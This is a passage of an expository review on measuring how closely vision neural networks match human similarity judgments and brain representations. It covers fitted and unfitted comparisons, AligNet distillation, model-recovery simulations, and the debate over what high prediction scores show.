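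With this method, the best of 53 networks reached a Pearson correlation of 0.888 on the 1,854 THINGS images. Averaging the dimensions predicted by several networks raised the correlation to 0.926. These images were not in the data used to fit each prediction, but the target similarities came from the same 49-dimensional model, not directly from people.

Tests on independent human judgments are more informative. The combined prediction reached 0.861 for 48 new photographs of objects in THINGS and 0.898 for 48 kinds of object that THINGS doesn't include. On three older sets of mixed objects, which people had rated or arranged, it reached up to 0.843. People also rated the 96 new images on the 49 dimensions. Similarities calculated from these ratings correlated with the human choices at 0.804 and 0.838, and adding the ratings to the combined network prediction did not significantly improve it.

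The method worked poorly within a single category. On Peterson and colleagues' sets of animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture and vegetables, no single network scored above 0.541, and the method beat the unfitted similarities in only 73 of 265 comparisons. The 49 dimensions came from comparisons between very different objects, so they contain little information about what makes two chairs look alike.

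Reviewers of *A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity* criticised its lack of noise ceilings, which left unclear how much the predictions could still improve. One also asked whether the networks already contained a humanlike structure or whether the fitting imposed it. The researchers replied that they planned to add ceilings where possible and would consider a test with shuffled labels. They also said they intended the method mainly as a tool for predicting similarity, not as evidence about how networks resemble people.

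### A teacher network and three levels of similarity

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) went further and retrained whole networks. They suspected that networks represent close relations well, such as those between dog breeds, but miss broader ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models choose the cat, because the models rely more on background colour and texture than people do.

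To test this, the researchers collected a new dataset called Levels, with odd-one-out choices from 473 people about ImageNet photographs. It has three kinds of triplet:

- *coarse-grained*, with images from three different categories;
- *fine-grained*, with three images from the same category;
- *class-boundary*, with two images from one category and one from another.

Five people judged each triplet. To estimate the noise ceiling, the researchers checked how often one person's choice matched the majority choice of the other four. They matched 61.9% of the time for coarse-grained triplets, 65.9% for fine-grained ones and 89.2% for class-boundary ones.

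Retraining a network directly on the THINGS choices failed because they cover only 1,854 photographs. The networks overfitted, and in almost all cases they became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example each. The researchers therefore used a "teacher" network to produce more training data:

1. They took SigLIP-So400m, a network trained to match images with text, and fitted a linear transform of its representation to the THINGS choices. The target was the estimated probability of each choice, so that the teacher would also learn how uncertain people are. This raised its accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of about 67%.
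2. They grouped about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into clusters based on the teacher's representation. They then made 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each choice. They called this dataset AligNet.
3. They retrained other networks, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities. This is called distillation. A penalty kept the students' weights close to their original values.

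In the first step, regularisation kept the transform from destroying what the teacher already knew. The penalty was

λ·‖W − cI‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and c is the average of the entries on W's diagonal. If λ is very large, W becomes almost cI, which multiplies all activations by the same number and leaves the order of the distances unchanged. A strong penalty therefore brings back the original geometry, whereas a ridge penalty pushes all the weights towards zero.

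The table shows how often each student's choice matched the majority of the five people, before and after retraining.

| Student | Original training | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | object labels | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| ViT-L | object labels | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| CapPa | image captions | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
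| DINOv1 | images only | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | images only | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| SigLIP | images with text | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |

The coarse-grained scores improved most, as the researchers had predicted. Before retraining, the two object classifiers were barely better than chance on these triplets, although they did well on class boundaries.

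All the students scored above the human figures for coarse-grained and class-boundary triplets, but they may not have reached the noise ceiling. The human figures measure how well a majority predicts one person, while the networks had to predict the majority itself, which is less noisy. Suppose that 62% of people favour one image on every triplet and the rest split evenly between the other two. A perfect model would match one person 62% of the time, but it would match the majority of five people about 80% of the time. So the students' 66% to 69% on coarse-grained triplets could be well below the correct ceiling.

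The improvement also appeared in other tasks. For ViT-B, the Spearman correlation with people's arrangements of 118 photographs rose from 0.06 to 0.75, and the correlation with ratings of Peterson and colleagues' mixed objects rose from 0.09 to 0.70. On the single-category sets, its average correlation rose only from 0.23 to 0.45, and DINOv1's hardly changed. The students' uncertainty also became more humanlike, in that their predictions tended to be least certain on the triplets that people took longest to answer.

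### How much came from the human judgments?

The students learned from a powerful teacher as well as from human choices, so Muttenthaler and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they distilled the same teacher without first fitting it to human data. In the other, they fitted only a linear transform to each student, leaving the network unchanged. The table shows the results on coarse-grained triplets.

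| Student | Original | Teacher without human data | Linear transform only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

For CapPa, DINOv2 and SigLIP, the linear transform produced most or all of the improvement. These networks therefore contained most of the information needed for the judgments, but their original distances gave it too little weight.

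ViT-B gained only five points from the linear transform, so retraining probably added information or made existing information much easier to extract. Almost two thirds of its total improvement came from copying a better network, the teacher without human data, and only the rest required human judgments.

The researchers also selected 200 pairs of photographs on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most about similarity. Both photographs in a pair came from the same category, and 49 people rated how similar their content was. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the version taught with human data and at −0.12 with the other, and every participant agreed more with the version taught with human data. However, the researchers told participants to ignore superficial visual features, which favours a network trained to group images by meaning.

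### Effects on other tasks

Retraining on AligNet usually made the networks better at ordinary computer vision tasks too. The main tests used a simple classifier trained on each network's representation:

- *Learning from one example per category.* Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 combinations of network and image collection in the main comparison. For DINOv2, accuracy on a collection of pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.
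- *New kinds of a familiar category.* In the BREEDS tests, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. Every type of network improved on all four tests.
- *Difficult natural photographs.* Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The benefit was smaller and less consistent for corrupted images and for drawings and sculptures, where the SigLIP networks became slightly worse. Retraining also had little effect on how well the networks predicted judgments of small distorted image patches.

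Students that learned from a teacher without human data kept most of the gain in learning from one example, so these results don't show that human judgments caused most of the improvement. Adding the human data helped further in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage. The BREEDS results are some evidence of a larger human contribution, because even the teacher improved when the researchers retrained it on its own AligNet choices.

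A similar approach works for video. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) retrained video networks on human judgments of how similar social scenes are. For one network, the variance explained rose from 0.043 to 0.160, with no loss in action recognition. A related version reached 0.165, which the paper describes as 78% of a split-half noise ceiling of 0.213. If that ceiling is the squared correlation between two halves of the participants, the Spearman-Brown formula would raise the explainable share of variance to about 0.63.

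When Chong and colleagues retrained their brain-encoding models to match individual people's similarity judgments, the models became worse at predicting brain activity for some participants. The loss varied from person to person and was proportionally much smaller than the gain in predicting judgments.

### What a smaller gap means

The strongest argument for fitting is that people may use the same features as a network but weight them differently. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, call this having the right features in the wrong proportions. For example, two networks that detect edges at every angle might contain the same information, but their unfitted distances would differ greatly if one devoted most of its units to a single angle. People also change what they attend to, so they may weight features differently when comparing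 chairs than when comparing animals.

Storrs and colleagues tested this idea with brain scans from 24 people who viewed 62 images. They reweighted the main dimensions of each layer in nine object-classification networks, then combined the layers. They scored the results on people and images left out of the fitting, and calculated the noise ceiling from the same left-out data. Before fitting, every layer of every network scored significantly below the ceiling's lower bound. After fitting, five of the nine networks had at least one layer that did not score significantly below it.

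They also fitted networks with random weights, which had not been trained to recognise objects. Fitting improved trained networks more than untrained ones, so the fitting procedure alone can't explain the results. Training had produced useful features, but in different proportions from those found in the brain.

Peterson and colleagues ran another check by shuffling the network features before fitting. The shuffled features never explained more than 1% of the variance in left-out data, which shows that ridge regression was not simply fitting noise.

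But neither check shows that the network's representation was organised like human judgments before fitting. A layer with thousands of features can support many similarity structures. If the layer encodes brightness, a linear transform could probably make it sort new photographs by brightness, just as another could make it separate animals from tools. Success on new images shows that the layer contains the relevant information in an easily extracted form, but the human data used for fitting determine how much weight each part of it gets.

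Retraining provides even weaker evidence about the original network. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a network with random starting weights on AligNet alone, and it predicted the THINGS choices almost as well as the pretrained students did. But when it learned ImageNet categories from one example each, its accuracy was only about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP. Training on similarity judgments can therefore make an untrained network's choices humanlike without giving it all the abilities of a well-trained network.

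Networks can also develop humanlike structure without learning from similarity judgments. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, networks that learned only very broad categories matched THINGS similarities better than a network trained on 1,000 categories. They also beat every other network in the comparison, including versions of CLIP and DINO, many of which had learned from far more images. Because the researchers did not fit these networks to the judgments, the result is better evidence of the effect of training than a high score after fitting would be.

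An unfitted evaluation is therefore better for testing whether a training task leads to humanlike representations, as Guo and colleagues did with faces. A linear fit is better for testing whether a layer contains the information people use, provided that the test includes new images and, if the conclusion is about people in general, new participants. But fitting can hide real differences between networks. The six students in the table scored between 35.5% and 57.4% on coarse-grained triplets before retraining, and between 65.7% and 68.6% afterwards. Scores this close make it hard to tell which network was originally most like people, and flexible fitting can even make the wrong model score highest.

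## Simulations in which the right model is known

In an experiment with people, nobody knows which network resembles them most, so a researcher who picks the wrong one may never find out. Model recovery tests the method on artificial data. The researcher uses one network to generate judgments with about as much noise as people's judgments contain, then scores all the candidate networks on them. If the method works, the network that generated the judgments should score highest. Each candidate takes a turn as the generator, and recovery accuracy is the share of simulations in which the generator scores highest.

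### Twenty networks and millions of artificial choices

Avitan and Golan used this test to find out whether a fitted evaluation identifies the right model. They collected 20 networks, including image classifiers, self-supervised networks and networks trained on images with text, and proceeded as follows:

1. They fitted a linear transform of each network's last representational layer to 4.5 million odd-one-out choices from THINGS.
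2. They adjusted the softmax temperature until each network's most probable choice had an average probability of 67.8%, the human noise ceiling. The artificial answers then varied about as much as people's.
3. They picked one network as the generator, showed it new random triplets, and drew one answer to each triplet from its probabilities.
4. They fitted all 20 networks to these answers from scratch. The generator had to compete like the others, without the transform it had used to produce the answers.
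5. They scored every network on triplets made up entirely of images left out of the fitting.

They repeated this 30 times for each generator, at 18 dataset sizes from 50 to 4.2 million training triplets. Picking a winner at random would give a recovery accuracy of 5%.

| Training triplets | Candidates | Recovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 20 | below 20% |
| 100,000 | 20 | below 50% |
| 4.2 million | 20 | below 80% |
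| 4.2 million | 30 | about 70% |

Accuracy levelled off at the largest dataset sizes, so collecting more choices would probably help little. Recovery also did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features, which gave all the transforms the same number of weights, so differences in the number of features were not the cause of the imperfect recovery.

For the last row, they added ten networks, most of them trained on images with text. They also checked whether the winner at least had the same type of training objective as the generator, which it did in 73.7% of simulations. The winner had the same type of architecture (convolutional network or vision transformer) in 70.3%.

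These figures are barely higher than the accuracy for individual networks, even though identifying the right network also counts as getting its type right. If the network that generated the data won in exactly 70% of simulations, only about an eighth of the wrong winners shared its type of objective. A researcher who picked the wrong network would therefore usually draw the wrong conclusion about training too.

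The simulations may exaggerate how often a researcher would choose the wrong network, because Avitan and Golan counted any lead as a win, however small, whereas a researcher might report two nearly equal networks as tied. But the largest simulations had about 525,000 test triplets, enough to make a lead of a fraction of a percentage point look significant in a test that doesn't account for variation between images.

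### Why the wrong network won

The errors favoured some networks over others. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 often ranked first when another network had generated the answers, while four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second on average on data they had generated.

CLIP ResNet-50 also had the highest accuracy on the real human choices after a full linear fit, at 59.6%. Given the simulations, this is weak evidence that it is the most humanlike of the 20 networks. Suppose each network is equally likely to be the right one, recovery accuracy is 78%, CLIP ResNet-50 always wins on its own data, and half of all errors favour it. It would then be the right network in only 31% of its wins.

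To explain the errors, Avitan and Golan measured how much fitting to human choices changed each network's RDM. Their measure of this shift is 1 minus the correlation between the RDMs before and after fitting. They also calculated the effective dimensionality of each fitted representation,

ED = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, one of the independent directions in which the activations vary. Three components with equal variance give an ED of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give only 1.5.

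| Network | Shift in RDM | ED after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 16 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.21 | 50 |
| NASNet Large | 0.52 | 118 |
| EfficientNet B7 | 0.55 | 218 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.62 | 53 |

The first two networks predicted the human choices best, and the analysis often failed to recover the last three. In a regression across all pairs of networks, a generator's lead over a rival was smaller if its own RDM had shifted a lot or its fitted representation had a high ED, and larger if the rival's RDM had shifted a lot.

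A likely reason is that every network starts the comparison with its original representation. A generator that needed a large transform to match human choices must relearn it from noisy answers. CLIP ResNet-50 needs only a small adjustment because its RDM already resembles the human one and all the generators were fitted to human choices.

The evidence for the shift is stronger than the evidence for dimensionality. When Avitan and Golan replaced ED with another measure of dimensionality, the effects of the shift remained significant but the effect of dimensionality did not.

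### Accuracy against identifiability

Less flexible fitting makes the right network easier to identify but lowers prediction accuracy. Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility, using the same level to generate the simulated answers and to fit the candidate networks. The table shows how accurately the networks predicted real human choices.

| Adjustment | Mean of 20 networks | CLIP ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 | Inception-ResNet-V2 |
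|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 47.8% | 53.7% | 36.9% |
| One weight per feature | 49.4% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 39.9% |
| Linear transform to 30 features | 55.7% | 59.4% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| Full linear transform | 55.5% | 59.6% | 59.3% | 50.7% |

With the full transform, CLIP ResNet-50 scored 59.6% and ViT-L/16 scored 59.3%. Without fitting, ViT-L/16 led by almost six points. The transform also shrank the gap between the best and worst of the 20 networks from 16.8 points to 8.9.

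Recovery accuracy fell as flexibility rose, because fitting the networks' RDMs to the same human target makes their predictions more alike. The full transform predicted no more accurately on average than the transform to 30 features, so its extra flexibility reduced recovery accuracy without improving prediction.

Avitan and Golan suggest changing the images, the fitting method or the networks. For example, researchers could restrict the fit to adjustments that resemble the differences between individual people, or build more specific hypotheses into the networks so that they need less fitting. Controversial stimuli are a promising choice of images. In simulations with added noise, Guo and colleagues recovered the right network more often from controversial faces than from random ones in all three of their image families.

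### Recovery without noise

There are other obstacles besides noise and fitting. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) asked whether comparing networks with brains can reveal the brain's architecture. They replaced the brain recordings with noiseless activations from a known target network. The six candidate networks included ordinary convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back into earlier processing. The target usually had the same architecture and training data as one candidate, but different starting weights.

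The first simulations used linear regression to predict each target unit from a candidate's features. The candidate with the target's architecture predicted best for most layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In some cases CORnet-S, which is recurrent, predicted ResNet18 best, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 had recurrent connections.

They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two systems arrange the same images and involves no fitting. It is closely related to comparing RDMs. The right architecture always had the highest CKA score, though some wrong ones came close.

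Han and colleagues then removed the target's architecture from the candidates and tested whether the comparisons could still show if the target used convolution or attention, the core operation of transformers. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. For many layers, neither CKA nor regression showed a significant difference between the two groups. Unfitted comparisons can therefore identify an exact match but still fail to show which kind of network the target is.

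Photographs and rendered objects separated the right architecture from the others better than images of texture and noise did. This comparison is not entirely fair, because there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of each of the other types.

One result suggests that regression scores may be near the limit of their usefulness. AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys' visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, so a higher score against the brain would be hard to interpret as a closer match in architecture. Han and colleagues recommend testing architecture separately, for instance with anatomical evidence or images designed to distinguish particular mechanisms.

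### Different features, similar RDMs

Two systems can also have similar RDMs because the features they use vary together in the test images. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) show this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* with a simple simulation in which one system compares items by distance and the other by angle.

Suppose one cluster of items is centred on the point (1, 8) and another on (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 units apart and lie in very different directions from the origin (their cosine similarity is 0.25), so both systems separate the clusters and their RDMs agree closely. If the centres are instead (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are still 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction, so only the first system separates the clusters and the agreement largely disappears.

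Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and its dependence on the test set a "modulation effect". They produced both in real networks by adding one coloured pixel to every training photograph. The pixel's position indicated the photograph's category, and a network trained on these images learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified images perfectly when they contained the pixel, but did little better than chance when they didn't.

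The researchers had placed the pixels so that categories far apart in a normally trained network also had pixels far apart in the image. On images with the pixel, the two networks' RDMs agreed almost as well as those of two normally trained networks. When the researchers used pixel positions unrelated to the distances between categories, the agreement was much lower.

The same manipulation worked with brain recordings. A network that relied on a small patch matched activity in the IT cortex of macaques as well as a network trained on natural photographs did, as long as the patch positions followed the distances in the monkeys' RDM.

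In the last experiment, the researchers chose the pixel positions without brain data. They placed the pixels for animate categories near one another and away from those for inanimate ones, with further groupings for faces and bodies. The resulting network matched human IT activity as well as a normally trained network did. This is the most worrying result for ordinary studies, because many features in real photographs follow the same hierarchy. For example, dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane.

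These experiments show that a high score can come from the wrong features, but not how often this happens. The researchers added the pixels themselves, and testing the networks on unaltered photographs immediately revealed that they relied on those pixels. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that such confounds produced the similarities reported in earlier studies.

Whether the match is an error also depends on what "representation" means. On one philosophical view, a representation consists only of the relations among its items, so two systems with the same RDM represent those items alike. On another, it also matters what each item's activity stands for, so a system that encodes a pixel's position differs from one that encodes an animal's shape, even if their RDMs match. Even on the first view, two systems that match on one set of images may not match on another.

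### The dispute over high scores

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue more broadly against inferring shared mechanisms from prediction scores. They distinguish "prediction-based experiments", which score a model across images that vary in many ways at once, from controlled experiments, which change one property to test a hypothesis. For example, comparing how well photographs and line drawings of the same objects are recognised can show how much recognition depends on shape instead of colour and texture, which a single score averaged over both kinds of image would hide.

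Bowers and colleagues also object that researchers usually compare networks that differ in architecture, training data and training task at once, so a difference in scores has no clear cause. Even when two networks differ in only one respect, researchers can't tell from an overall score which properties of the images produced the match. Bowers and colleagues conclude that networks account for almost no findings from psychological research on vision, and that systems that have little in common with human vision can still predict well.

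Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, apply the argument to Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a later version based on "severe testing", the view that evidence supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim were it false. Model recovery can be used to check whether a test meets this standard. In Avitan and Golan's simulations, a wrong network won more than a fifth of the time even with millions of choices, so winning a fitted comparison is not a very severe test.

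Several replies accept many of the failures but reject the pessimistic conclusion. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree that current networks fail many psychological tests, including some that involve similarity judgments. But they point out that networks once relied on texture much more than people do, while some newer ones rely on shape about as much as people do. The whole approach may therefore still be sound even though today's networks fail these tests.

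Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, are less optimistic about scaling. They report that the mismatch between human and network strategies grows as networks become larger and more accurate. They propose keeping deep networks but improving their training data and learning algorithms.

Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology, arguing that such flexible models let researchers study human representations as a whole without neglecting individual phenomena. Bowers and colleagues themselves acknowledge a related advantage of networks, since traditional psychological models of vision typically can't identify objects in natural photographs. A model that explains one effect in line drawings may make no prediction about which of two photographed faces looks more like a third.

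The two sides are partly defending different claims. A high score on new images is good evidence that a network predicts judgments of similar images, which is enough for many practical uses. It is much weaker evidence that the network uses the same features as people, which controlled experiments are better suited to testing. The two approaches can also be combined. Guo and colleagues used prediction scores, but compared networks with the same architecture and reported separate results for frontal and turned heads. The network trained to identify synthetic faces was among the weakest on frontal faces but came third when the heads were turned, a difference that one overall score would not have shown.

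### The model that is never among the candidates

Avitan and Golan's simulations always included the correct model among the candidates, which a real experiment can't do because none of the networks exactly matches the human representation. Avitan and Golan therefore describe successful recovery as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable comparison. A method that fails to identify the right model among the candidates is unlikely to be trustworthy when all of them are wrong, but a method that passes the test could still favour a network for the wrong reasons.

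The simulations are also easier than a real experiment in other ways. The network that generated the answers was itself one of the candidate models for predicting them, whereas Guo and colleagues used a separately trained copy as the generator. The artificial answers also followed exactly the kind of linear transform and choice rule that the analysis assumed, and people's answers may not.

The simulated noise was also simpler than the noise in human data. Avitan and Golan matched its overall amount to human data, but they generated every simulated answer from one shared representation plus random variation. In THINGS, some of the variation probably reflects lasting differences between participants, and the simulations can't show whether these differences would bias the comparison towards one network.

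Unfitted comparisons have a better record when the right model is available. Schütt and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data from known networks and on real brain recordings, using a large dataset as the ground truth for the recordings, and found that the conclusions generalised correctly. These tests do not show what a winning network has in common with people when all the candidates are wrong. A more realistic simulation would exclude the network that generated the data from the candidates, then test whether the winner shares the property under study with it, such as its training objective. Han and colleagues did this for architecture, and the answer was often unclear even without noise.
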